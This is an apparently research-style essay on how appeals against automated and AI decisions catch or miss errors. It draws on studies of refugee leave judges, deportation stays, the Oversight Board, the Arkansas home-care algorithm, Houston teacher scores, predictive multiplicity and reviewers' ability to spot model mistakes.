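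Chance or differences in caseload could explain some variation, but are unlikely to explain this much across so many files. The judges may rank the cases in roughly the same order but differ over how strong a case has to be, or they may disagree about which cases are strong. Either way, a refugee with a good case is worse off with a strict judge. Grant rates can't show which explanation is right, but one could check whether the cases that strict judges let through win more often at the hearing than those that lenient judges let through. If they do, the strict judges are at least keeping the best cases.

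Applicants who got leave went on to win about 40% of the time, usually before a different judge. Rehaag inferred that some applications that failed at the leave stage would have won before most of the judges who hear full cases.

*Not Just the Luck of the Draw?* (Liew, Zambelli and colleagues, 2021) examined whether good cases were being lost. Five researchers with experience of refugee law read 50 files from Rehaag's first period, 8 in which the judge had granted leave and 42 in which the judge had refused it. They thought all 8 grants were justified. Of the refusals, they considered 7 justified and 13 legally wrong. In one of the 13, the Board had ignored a letter supporting the applicant's story and had also ignored that the applicant's father had won refugee status on similar facts. The lawyer had raised both points with the judge.

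In the remaining 22 refusals, the Board's decision looked open to challenge, but the lawyer's work was so poor that the judge may have had little to base a decision on. Across all 50 files, 21 of the sworn statements did not adequately reconstruct the tribunal's record. Many lawyers argued that their client deserved asylum, when they needed to show what the Board had done wrong.

The study is small, and the files were not a strictly random sample. Each file had only one reader, apart from a test case that all of them read, and the readers knew the judge's decision. Refugee lawyers may also find more cases arguable than judges do. But even if they were too generous about half of the 13 refusals, the leave judges would still have turned away about as many good, properly argued cases as they let in.

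Rehaag thought it unlikely that poor lawyering could explain the low and uneven grant rates, but Liew and colleagues think it might. It could explain why the average is low, but not why judges differ, unless the same judges kept getting the worst lawyers' files. Some judges may look past a bad submission while others hold the applicant to it, but then the result still depends on the judge.

Rehaag proposes that Parliament abolish or reform the leave requirement, or that the judge who grants leave also hear the case. He also suggests that leave judges ask whether any of their colleagues might find the case arguable, even if they themselves don't. This would make strict judges more lenient, which should let through cases like the one with the ignored letter. It would help less with the 22 badly argued cases, where the judge needed the tribunal's file. For AI decisions, the equivalent of supplying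 that file would be to send the gatekeeper the system's inputs and output automatically, so that a good case doesn't depend on the appellant knowing what to ask for.

### Early guesses about who will win

Decisions on permission to appeal are hard to check because a refused case never gets a hearing. American deportation appeals let us check a similar judgment. The government may deport people while their appeals are pending unless the court grants a "stay", and the court's decision on the stay depends heavily on how likely it thinks the appeal is to succeed. The appeal continues either way, so we can compare the court's early estimate with the final ruling.

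In *Justice on the Fly*, Marouf, Kagan and Gill (2014) examined a sample of 1,646 cases and found 82 in which somebody had asked for a stay and later won the appeal. The courts had refused the stay in 39 of these (48%). Marouf and colleagues compare this to a cancer test that misses half of the people who turn out to have the disease.

A court can refuse a stay for other reasons, such as doubting that deportation would do irreparable harm. That explanation is weaker in asylum or torture cases, where a strong argument for the appeal is also a strong argument that deportation would be dangerous. In those cases, the courts still refused stays to 15 of the 34 people who later won.

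Some courts did much better than others. The Third Circuit granted stays to all seven people who went on to win and to only 15% of those who lost. The Sixth also granted stays to all seven of its later winners, but to 44% of the losers too. The Seventh granted them to 14 of 18 winners and 20% of losers. The most puzzling results came from the Ninth, which granted 63% of requests overall but still denied stays to about half of its fifteen later winners. These numbers are small enough that a few different rulings would change the comparison, but they suggest that granting many stays is different from being good at recognising a strong case. A gatekeeper can always miss fewer good cases by letting more cases in, but must be better informed or better at judging to do so without also letting in more bad ones.

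The government's lawyers had trouble recognizing appeals with merit too. In 44 cases they eventually asked the court to send the matter back for another look, which amounted to admitting that the appeal had some merit, but they had opposed a stay in 33 of those cases. Marouf and colleagues think the lawyers could assess a case properly only after the other side had filed its full written argument. Most people who select appeals have to choose before that argument is written.

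*Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals better than human* (de Menezes-Neto and Clementino, 2022) tested 5 Brazilian federal judges and 17 judicial clerks on an even harder task, predicting the results of 690 appeals from small claims courts, most of which deal with social security and other benefits. They had worked in the federal courts for eleven years on average. They saw only the text of the first decision, with none of the arguments on appeal. The researchers also trained several language models on 612,961 earlier appeals and had them make predictions from the same text.

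Appeal panels in these courts uphold 79% of decisions, so someone who predicted "upheld" every time would be right 79% of the time and would never find a wrong decision. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of both kinds of mistake:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of reversals predicted correctly, TN the number of upheld decisions predicted correctly, FP the number of upheld decisions mistaken for reversals, and FN the number of reversals missed. Perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The experts scored 0.125, and the models scored between 0.19 and 0.35 on the same cases.

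Suppose a gatekeeper may admit 21% of the appeals, the same share that the panels reverse. If the gatekeeper chose at random, 21% of the admitted appeals would succeed. With the experts' score, about 31% would succeed, and with the best model's score, about 49%. The experts, who were experienced judges and clerks reading only the decision, did a little better than chance. The best model did clearly better than the experts, but about half of its picks would still be wrong.

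The study has some weaknesses. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino write that every model beat even the highest plausible estimate of the experts' score, which was 0.226, but the weakest model scored 0.186. Only one expert looked at each appeal, and the experts were volunteers. The models date from 2022 and are far behind current ones, so their scores are little guide to how well a machine could do this today.

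More importantly, the experts and models were predicting how a panel would rule, not judging whether the first decision was right. A model can predict that panels will usually reverse a certain kind of benefit refusal without any information about whether they should. Suppose reviewers of AI decisions tend to accept whatever the system recommends. A model trained on their rulings would predict that appeals against the system will fail, and a gatekeeper who relied on it would turn away the cases that reviewers had been getting wrong. The overturn rate might even go up, because the gatekeeper would be sending reviewers the cases they were already inclined to reverse.

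De Menezes-Neto and Clementino suggest using such predictions to help people decide whether to appeal. This seems safer than using them to turn people away, as long as the appellant can ignore the prediction. Their experiment does not show how much better the experts would have done with the appellant's arguments and the full record. The Canadian files suggest that this extra information could matter a great deal.

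### Appeals against social media companies

On social media, where software makes many of the first decisions, gatekeepers face far more appeals than any of these courts. Spending one minute on each of the Oversight Board's 558,235 appeals from 2024 would take about 9,300 hours, or a year's full-time work for five or six people. That would be affordable, and a minute is enough for some posts, though not for a patient's medical file. Anyone who could read the Portuguese words on the breast cancer picture could have seen that its removal was a mistake.

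But the Board doesn't choose cases only to find mistakes. It may pass over hundreds of simple mistakes to take a difficult post because the rule behind it needs clarifying, and it would be doing its job correctly. We therefore can't learn much from its selections about whether it could find wrong removals if it tried.

It is encouraging that in nearly half of the Board's 2024 decisions, Meta reversed itself once the Board had picked the post. These concessions came from the opposing party, whereas at the Supreme Court the people who choose the cases also decide them. But Meta may have conceded partly because restoring one post takes less work than defending its removal, much as insurers may give up appeals they could have won. We also don't know how often Meta would reverse itself on appeals the Board didn't pick. If it would do so nearly half the time on any appeal it re-examined, the Board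 could be choosing at random. Meta could find out by re-examining a few hundred appeals that the Board passed over.

However well the Board chooses appeals, it can correct very few mistakes one at a time. If 1% of the 2024 appeals concerned a wrong decision, there were more than 5,500 wrong decisions, while the Board made only 65 rulings. It can help most of these users only by getting Meta to change its rules or software, and Meta's removal of fifteen more breast cancer posts shows that this can fail.

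The EU's out-of-court dispute bodies, such as Appeals Centre Europe, are supposed to resolve individual complaints, so a user's case doesn't need to be important. In the year to March 2026, the Centre made more than 150 times as many decisions as the Oversight Board made in 2024.

Yet in most of these disputes the user won by default, because the platform never sent the content. The Centre had accepted all of them, but the platforms effectively controlled which ones anyone would judge on the merits. Reviewers overturned 59% of the decisions they could examine, but we can't assume that the same share of the others were wrong. A platform might send content mainly when it expects to win, in which case the unexamined decisions would be wrong more often. Or it might send whatever its staff can find most easily, in which case we can't tell whether the unexamined decisions would be wrong more or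 less often.

A default ruling avoids rewarding a company for withholding evidence, but it doesn't show whether the classifier that removed the post works well. A platform that wanted to improve its software would therefore learn nothing from 72% of the Centre's rulings.

### How wrong refusals drop out along the way

To see how much a gatekeeper's skill matters, suppose an AI system refuses 100,000 applications and 10,000 of the refusals are wrong. People appeal 20% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones, so they know something about whether they have a case, as in Shavell's model, but far from everything. That makes 2,000 appeals against wrong refusals and 4,500 against right ones. The gatekeeper admits 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, which is slightly worse than the Seventh Circuit did with stays. The reviewer then hears 2,750 cases, 1,400 about wrong refusals and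 1,350 about right ones.

If the reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones, there are 1,120 deserved reversals and 135 undeserved ones. The overturn rate is 1,255 out of 2,750, or 46%. The organisation has corrected only 1,120 of its 10,000 mistakes, or 11%, but could look fairly open to correction by publishing the overturn rate. Of the other 8,880 mistakes, 8,000 were never appealed, the gatekeeper turned away 600, and the reviewer wrongly upheld 280.

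The share of mistakes corrected is the product of the three rates for wrong refusals, or 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.112. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the system at a time.

| Change | Hearings | Overturn rate | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,750 | 46% | 11% |
| Gatekeeper picks 2,750 appeals at random | 2,750 | 32% | 7% |
| Gatekeeper makes no mistakes | 2,000 | 80% | 16% |
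| No gatekeeper, so every appeal gets a hearing | 6,500 | 32% | 16% |
| Twice as many wrongly refused people appeal | 4,150 | 57% | 22% |

For the same number of hearings, a gatekeeper who chooses appeals well gets 1,120 mistakes corrected, compared with 677 if appeals are chosen at random. But a perfect gatekeeper gets no more mistakes corrected than having no gatekeeper at all, because both let every wrongly refused appellant through to the reviewer. With a perfect gatekeeper, though, the organisation needs only 2,000 hearings instead of 6,500 and makes 450 fewer undeserved reversals. An organisation that can hear only a few thousand appeals would therefore correct quite a lot more mistakes by hiring more skilled gatekeepers, but one that can hear every appeal would not.

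Getting more wrongly refused people to appeal does more than either, though the last row is optimistic because free help with appeals would probably also attract people who were rightly refused. If filing doubled in both groups, the reviewer would hear 5,500 cases and still correct 22% of the mistakes, twice as many as at the start. The overturn rate would not reflect this improvement, because it would still be 46%.

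The rates in this example are invented, and a real organisation would find most of them hard to measure, since it would have to know which refusals were wrong. But whatever the other rates are, appeals can't correct a larger share of the mistakes than the share of wrongly refused people who file them. If only 20% appeal, even a perfect gatekeeper and a perfect reviewer can correct no more than 20% of the mistakes. To reach the other 8,000 people, the organisation would have to look for mistakes nobody has complained about, for instance by auditing refusals at random.

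## Which mistakes can be seen in one case, and which need knowledge of the model?

An appeal that passes initial screening usually reaches the reviewer as one person's file, containing the decision, some of the data behind it and whatever the appellant has added. Some mistakes are obvious from the file, but others don't appear in it.

### False inputs

False inputs are the easiest mistakes to find. Freiesleben and colleagues give examples from lending. An applicant may have changed jobs since the lender recorded her employment, or the court record in her file may belong to somebody else with the same name. She can prove either with a document, without knowing how the model works. But she has to see the data first, and she normally knows only what she typed into the form.

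Proving that an input was false doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, because the correct value might have led to the same result. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to give applicants "what-if" access, which would let them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. If the corrected data turn a refusal into an approval, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without casting doubt on its own model.

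Without such access, even a simple factual appeal involves guesswork. A participant at the workshop that Landau and colleagues organised described hearings over home care for disabled people. A nurse answers 286 questions about the claimant, but the algorithm uses only 60 of the answers. To win, the claimant has to show that the nurse got one of those 60 wrong, without knowing which they are. If every answer were equally likely to be wrong, a claimant who found three mistakes would have about an even chance that the algorithm used none of those three answers.

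### Missed circumstances

Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact like the broken leg in Meehl's example "overruling evidence". Their example is a student accused of cheating who can produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes. They prove that if a model makes the best possible use of its information, giving it more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, nobody has a model that combines the original data with the appellant's new evidence, so the appellant has to argue how much that evidence matters.

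A broken leg is enough to overrule a prediction that someone will go to the cinema, whatever the model's estimate, because it reduces the chance to almost nothing. Most evidence is weaker, so the reviewer needs to know the model's estimate and the threshold for the decision. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment (odds of 4 to 1) and the model gives an applicant 70% (odds of 2.33 to 1). She now has a permanent job offer. That is enough to change the decision if such offers are at least about 1.7 times as common among similar people who repay as among those who default (4 ÷ 2.33). If the model had given her 30%, they would have to be more than nine times as common. A reviewer who knows only that the lender refused her can't tell which of these situations she is in. The reviewer also needs to know what the model has already taken into account, because ten years of punctual rent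 payments are no reason to overrule a model that used them.

Some reviewers won't consider such evidence. The legal test in the home-care hearings was whether the care was medically necessary, but according to the workshop participant, a judge might ask only whether the nurse had filled in the form correctly and treat it as irrelevant that the claimant needed two hours to get out of bed. Fewer than 5% of these appeals succeeded. Landau and colleagues recommend that appellants always have the right to present legally relevant facts that the software left out.

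Idaho had a similar problem after it introduced a formula for home-care budgets around 2011. Some people's funds fell by as much as 42%. In The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020), Richard Eppink of the civil liberties group ACLU of Idaho describes officials who heard appeals and thought it "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the result. They may have been right about their expertise, since the state kept the formula secret, but an official doesn't need the formula to see that a person can't wash without help.

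### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can be unsound even when every entry in a person's file is true. A well-known example is the algorithm that health systems used to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help. It predicted how much patients would cost to treat, not how much care they needed. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The Markup lists poorer access to care, poverty and discrimination by doctors among the possible reasons for the difference in cost.

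Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that among patients the algorithm had given the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

One patient's appeal could not have revealed this, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, at a given score, white patients have three chronic illnesses on average and Black patients have four, with a standard deviation of two in each group. If the reviewer compared one Black patient with one white patient at that score, the white patient would be sicker about 36% of the time. With a hundred patients from each group, the difference between the averages would be three and a half times its standard error, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

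Some obvious checks on the model would also have missed the problem. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs might have shown that the algorithm predicted them well. Someone checking its inputs for race would have found nothing, because race wasn't one of them. There might not have been any appeals to review either, because patients the algorithm passed over had probably not applied for anything and so wouldn't have received a refusal.

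Yet a reviewer who knew only that the algorithm predicted costs could have suspected the problem without doing any statistics. Confirming the suspicion took data on many patients. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the manufacturer found the same bias in records of more than 3.5 million people. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version that predicted a combination of costs and active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

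A doctor can sometimes recognise an unsound model from a single prediction. Landau and colleagues describe a model that learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. In the training data they did die less often, because hospitals sent them quickly to intensive care. A doctor who saw a low risk score for an asthmatic patient with pneumonia would know that the score made no medical sense. The cost algorithm was harder to catch, because a middling score for a fairly ill patient doesn't look strange.

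### Houston's teachers could not check their scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with software from a private company, SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the Texas average, then divided the difference by its standard error to get an index. Teachers with an index below −2 went into the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it considered ineffective. In 2014, the teachers' union sued on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017).

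In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas described how little anyone could check teachers' scores. Teachers received a list of their students and a general description of the method, and the district admitted that they could not reproduce their scores from this information. The teachers' expert couldn't either, despite having far more access to the underlying code than any teacher. The district could not help, because SAS kept its code secret from the district as well, and the district did not audit the scores it received.

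Giving each teacher her complete file would not have solved the problem, because her score depended on how her students compared with everyone else's. A mistake in another teacher's data could make her score wrong even if her own file was accurate. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate a single score after finding a mistake. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change all the other teachers' results. Even a tiny error could matter, because scores of −2.01 and −1.99 fell into different categories.

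The judge, Stephen Smith, compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples were later destroyed, so the controllers couldn't have them tested again, and an appeal court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers had an even better argument in one respect, because a second laboratory can repeat a drug test if it has the sample, but nobody outside SAS could repeat the calculation of a teacher's score.

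Smith separated the question of whether a score was calculated correctly from whether it measured good teaching. He allowed the teachers to go to trial over their inability to check the calculation. He rejected their argument that the scores were too poor a measure for the district to use. He reasoned that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and that one of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The teachers had also argued that the method was biased according to the type and size of class. As with the hospital algorithm, only a comparison of many teachers could show whether the method was biased.

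The case settled in October 2017 without a ruling that any teacher's score was wrong. The case is good evidence that nobody could rule out mistakes, but it doesn't show how many there were.

### Arkansas found its mistakes in court

In Arkansas, a lawsuit did reveal specific mistakes. Nurses had long decided how many hours of home care disabled people on a state programme should get. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says it began using an algorithm instead in January 2016. A nurse still asked the questions, but software used the answers to sort people into categories, which determined their hours. Tech Policy Press reports that nearly half of the people on the programme lost hours.

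Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. She could see that the same needs had produced a very different result, which was a good reason to ask for a review but didn't prove that the new figure was wrong. State officials argued that the old system had been open to favouritism, so a reviewer might have concluded that the nurse had been too generous before.

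Another recipient, Ethel Jacobs, took the department to federal court. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, asked Brant Fries, one of the algorithm's designers, to work out her category himself from her assessment. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had been using the wrong calculation, and the state agreed to restore her hours. The company running the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. According to The Markup, this had reduced the hours of hundreds of people.

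The company accepted that it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, but Fries denied that the diabetes problem was an error. The company had installed a version of the algorithm, also used in New York, that did not consider diabetes. Whether this was an error depends on which version Arkansas had meant to adopt, which nobody could learn from Jacobs's medical records.

Ordinary appeals had not uncovered either problem. De Liban said that nine of the 196 people who appealed at one stage won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. On its own, that success rate could mislead someone into thinking the algorithm was nearly always right. Some officials suggested in emails that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to challenge the cuts, although the department itself had not noticed the coding mistake.

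Finding the mistakes took far more work than an ordinary appeal allows. Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* records that the court awarded Legal Aid the cost of 378.9 hours of legal work, plus about $8,000 for taking witnesses' testimony before trial. Even then, Jacobs won *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016) because the state had given her inadequate notice, not because of the coding. She lost her claim that the state lacked clear standards.

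Seven other recipients sued in a state court, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43% on average. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them and ruled that they did not have to go through the department's appeals first, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018, the lower court barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. An ordinary appeal could not have achieved this because, as Tech Policy Press points out, the algorithm stays the same after somebody wins, and the next person has to fight the same problem.

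Organisations that handle many complaints are better placed to notice such patterns. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems. People who had clearly been harmed by a system usually brought the challenge themselves. Public-interest groups supported some of them, and also took up harms that were spread across many people or hard to trace to any one victim. De Liban's office had received a stream of similar complaints before it sued, which gave it a clue that no single recipient had.

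### Predictions that no single outcome can test

A reviewer can at least look for the right answer when the question is whether the Arkansas software followed the intended rules or whether a student cheated, but a prediction about the future may have no right answer yet.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 loan applicants a 20% risk of default. If the model is accurate, about 20 of them will default. But whether one applicant repays or defaults, neither would show that the model was wrong about her, because it gave her an 80% chance of repaying and a 20% chance of defaulting. If the lender refuses her the loan, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction.

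The results for the whole group are more informative. If the true risk is 20%, there will be between 12 and 28 defaults more than 95% of the time, so 35 defaults would be strong evidence that the model underestimates the risk of such people. But the lender can count the defaults only if it makes the loans. If it refuses everybody with a predicted risk above 15%, it never finds out whether they were as risky as the model predicted. It could find out by lending to a few of them at random, which would cost money.

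Even a well-tested risk of 20% depends partly on what information the model uses. Suppose half of the 100 applicants are nurses, of whom 10% default, and the other half do riskier jobs, and 30% of them default. A model that doesn't use occupation gives everybody 20%, while one that does gives the nurses 10% and the others 30%. Both models predict the right number of defaults. Yet a lender that refuses anyone above 15% would refuse every nurse with the first model and accept every nurse with the second. A nurse refused under the first model could fairly say on appeal that the lender had missed a relevant circumstance. To prove it, she would need the repayment records of many other nurses, which is much harder than proving that someone has a broken leg.

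If the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,000 on a default, its break-even threshold is a 20% risk of default (0.8 × $1,000 = 0.2 × $4,000). It refuses applicants with a 25% risk, even though most of them would repay, because the losses on defaults would exceed the profits on the other loans. A reviewer who asks whether the applicant "would have repaid" is therefore not reviewing the lender's decision, which was that the risk was too high.

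A reviewer hearing an appeal against a prediction can use the file to check the applicant's data and consider evidence that the model lacked. With the score and the threshold, the reviewer can also check whether the lender followed its own rule. The reviewer needs records of other borrowers to find out whether people with the applicant's score default as often as the model predicts.

### Equally good models that disagree

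An appeal could also examine whether another model as accurate as the lender's would have accepted the applicant. Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers. Each gets 850 right and 150 wrong. They share 100 of those mistakes, and each makes 50 that the other avoids. The two models are equally accurate, but they disagree about 100 people, and each is right in 50 of those cases.

An applicant has a new job and substantial savings. Model A refuses her because it gives more weight to time in a job, while Model B accepts her because it gives more weight to savings. The test results give the lender no reason to prefer either model. This is called predictive multiplicity. The choice of model may be even more arbitrary than in this example, since two models can differ just because their training began from different random numbers.

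Freiesleben and colleagues propose that lenders train many such models and tell applicants how far they agree. Suppose 60 out of 100 models refuse the applicant and 40 accept her. If refusing is what her data justify, 40 of the models are wrong. If accepting is, 60 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance is at least

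θ = min(share of models that refuse, share of models that accept)

This assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to think its chosen model better than the others.

The figure would help a reviewer, but it can never be more than 50%, so it can't show on its own that a refusal was probably wrong. It is also 10% whether 90 of the models refuse her or 90 accept her. Her case looks much stronger if 90 accept her, because the lender then happened to use one of only ten that don't. A reviewer should therefore ask for both the share that accept her and the share that refuse her, not just the smaller one.

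Agreement among the models is not very reassuring either. If a hospital trained a hundred models to predict health costs, they might agree about nearly every patient and still all underestimate the needs of Black patients. Comparing models reveals arbitrary choices in how the developers trained them, but not mistakes that all the models share.

A lender could object to reversing a decision just because other models disagree with it. It has to set a cutoff somewhere, and some of the people it accepted also owe their result to its choice of model. It would also have to train and maintain many models that meet the same standards, which Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge could be a significant burden. Disagreement between models seems to justify a fresh review by a person more than automatic approval.

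### When a language model makes the decision

If an organisation uses a large language model to read applications and recommend decisions, it can be hard even to establish which system was used for a particular decision. The supplier may replace the model with a newer version under the same product name, and the organisation can rewrite its instructions to the model at any time. The system used for the original decision may therefore no longer exist by the time a reviewer hears the appeal.

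The instructions given to a language model can matter as much as a threshold does in a conventional model, but applicants don't normally see them. An organisation might tell the model to treat unexplained gaps in employment as a bad sign. A reviewer who is allowed to read that instruction needs no technical training to ask whether it is fair to people who took time off to care for a child. This can make a language model easier to review than a formula with hundreds of weights, although the instructions alone don't show how closely the model followed them.

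The same model may also give different answers to the same application, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If a model would refuse a certain application 70% of the time, two people who submitted identical copies of it would get different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Reducing the randomness makes the answers more consistent but not always identical, because small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic can sometimes change a word.

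Landau and colleagues recommend that a government system be able to reproduce any decision that somebody challenges, giving the same output for the same inputs. They want agencies to keep thorough records of each version so that this is possible. An agency using a language model would have to save at least the full instructions, the documents it supplied, the model's exact version and settings, and the answer. From these records, a reviewer could tell what the model did, but not whether it would do it again. Landau and colleagues add that some AI techniques may be incompatible with a right to challenge decisions, and that agencies should not use them where that right matters.

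### Matching mistakes to knowledge

The table sets out what a reviewer needs in order to recognise each kind of mistake.

| Mistake | Example | What reveals it | Visible in one file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False input | A court record belonging to someone else | Knowledge of the case, and of which inputs count | Yes |
| Missed circumstance | A broken leg | Knowledge of the case or the field; for weaker evidence, also the score and threshold | Yes, if the reviewer may consider it |
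| Coding mistake | Cerebral palsy in Arkansas | The intended rules and a fresh calculation | Only as an odd result |
| Wrong target | Health costs used for health needs | The model's stated target, then records of many people | Rarely |
| Inaccurate risk for a group | 35 defaults where the model predicted 20 | Outcomes for many similar people | No |
| Arbitrary choice of model | Models A and B | Results from other equally accurate models | No |
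| Unlawful use | An algorithm replacing a review that the law requires | The law, and how the organisation used the output | Sometimes |

### What a reviewer should know about the model

Much of what a reviewer needs to know about a specific model would fit on a page or two, readable without technical training. This document should first state the model's purpose, both as its developers intended it and as the organisation uses it, because the two can differ. It should then state the *target*, the exact thing that the model predicts. An alert reviewer of the hospital algorithm would have become suspicious on reading that its target was "total health costs".

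The reviewer should also have the inputs, with the appellant's own values and a note of which ones affect the result, as well as the appellant's score and the threshold. The version matters because, as in Arkansas, a mistake may be in one version and not another. Finally, there should be a list of known failures, including any that earlier appeals or lawsuits have revealed. If Arkansas's hearing officers had known that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, they could have picked out the affected appeals from the diagnosis alone. (Whether reviewers who have such information really do catch more mistakes is a question for experiments.)

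An error rate is easy to read, but producing one takes statistical training. Someone has to decide who counts as similar to the appellant, find out what happened to those people and compare it with what the model predicted. There may be too few similar people to estimate the rate precisely. If the model was wrong about 4 out of 40, its measured error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. A reviewer who saw only the 10% would think the estimate was much more certain than it is.

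It also takes a specialist to confirm that the code follows the intended rules, work out which inputs change the result, compare the model with equally accurate alternatives, and judge the training data. Landau and colleagues suggest that organisations disclose how they collected the data, whom they included and how they measured each input. Most people can read these disclosures, but it takes some expertise to recognise that, for example, the data include too few people over eighty. A specialist can do most of this work once for each version of a model, and everyone who reviews its decisions can then use the results.

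Even a document that anyone could read may be hard to get. People in Idaho had been in court over the state's home-care formula since 2012, and had spent tens of thousands of dollars on experts to find its flaws. When the state developed a replacement, it tried to stop them from seeing the user's manual, but a judge rejected that attempt in March 2024. In Houston, the district couldn't have briefed a reviewer properly because SAS had not shown it the code. Landau and colleagues recommend that governments address this before buying a system, with contracts that prevent suppliers from using trade secrecy to block a challenge.

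## Do reviewers who understand the model catch more of its mistakes?

A briefing on the model is useful only if it helps the reviewer choose which decisions to reverse. A reviewer who reads it and simply reverses more decisions of every kind is more lenient, but no better at spotting mistakes. Experiments therefore need to measure both how often people reject the machine's answer when it is wrong and how often they reject it when it is right. In the earlier example of the $10,000 treatment, those rates were 80% and 20%, a gap of 60 percentage points. Some of the gaps that researchers have measured are much smaller.

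### Call screeners who worked around a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from welfare, criminal justice and mental health records. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or higher, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

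For a time, the software retrieved some of these records incorrectly, often returning a zero where the family had a history. The screeners did not know this, and although the scores they saw were usually close to what the model would have given with the right data, some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

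When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right, because among the families investigated, the agency offered services after social workers' visits to more than half of those whose score was too low, but to only 15% of the others.

The screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated these families less often only in the top band of scores. They investigated 66% of all the families that the system marked for near-automatic investigation, and still investigated 57% of those that it should not have marked. People appeal against scores that are too high, since a family has no reason to complain about one that is too low. Screeners may have feared missing an abused child more than troubling a family needlessly. A reviewer at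 an insurance company might have the opposite priorities.

These screeners knew the case and had domain expertise, but had no special knowledge of the model. They had heard the call and could look up the original records, and many had done the job before the score existed. The fault was a false input, and the correct one was available elsewhere in the computer system. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and experience probably helped, though they could not test either separately. They also wonder whether people who start the job with the score already in place would do as well.

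The study is limited as evidence about appeals because it counts a screener as correcting the machine when the decision fits the score the model should have produced. If the model itself had been unsound, as the hospital-cost algorithm was, a screener could have matched the corrected score and still made the wrong decision.

### People who saw the formula

The screeners saw only a number. Showing them how the model reached it might not have helped. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing its large errors.

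Their four experiments had 3,800 participants, all laypeople recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side, most of them with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula. The shorter version of the formula had two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone practised on ten flats and learned the true price after each one.

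The last flat in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although hardly anybody in a one-bedroom flat needs them. People who had seen the formula could have worked out the size of this addition, yet they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who had not. People without any model gave lower estimates than either group. This flat was fictional, so it had no true price. But on a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the people who saw the formula were also further from the actual price.

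A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price on their own before they were shown the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. The fourth had 800 participants, some of whom saw a warning in red that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and the harm from seeing the formula largely disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who were busy with the formula had overlooked that the flat was unusual.

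Model-specific literacy may still help reviewers. Participants who saw the two-feature formula understood how the model worked, since they predicted its output best. (Those who saw the eight-feature formula predicted it worst.) But the two-feature group had not learned where the model failed, because all ten practice flats had ordinary layouts. Telling them that the model overprices flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms would probably have been more useful than showing them the formula. The participants were also amateurs working quickly on a task with little at stake for them. A reviewer with a week to study a patient's file may be less likely to miss an obvious error.

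### Training in AI

Even people with a technical background can miss a model's problems when they have such information. In 2020, researchers asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to examine a model that predicted people's incomes, using software that charts how much each input contributes to a prediction. The researchers had prepared questions about six problems. For one problem, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four participants noticed. On average, participants found two or three of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38, could not explain it, and decided that it made sense because it was in the chart.

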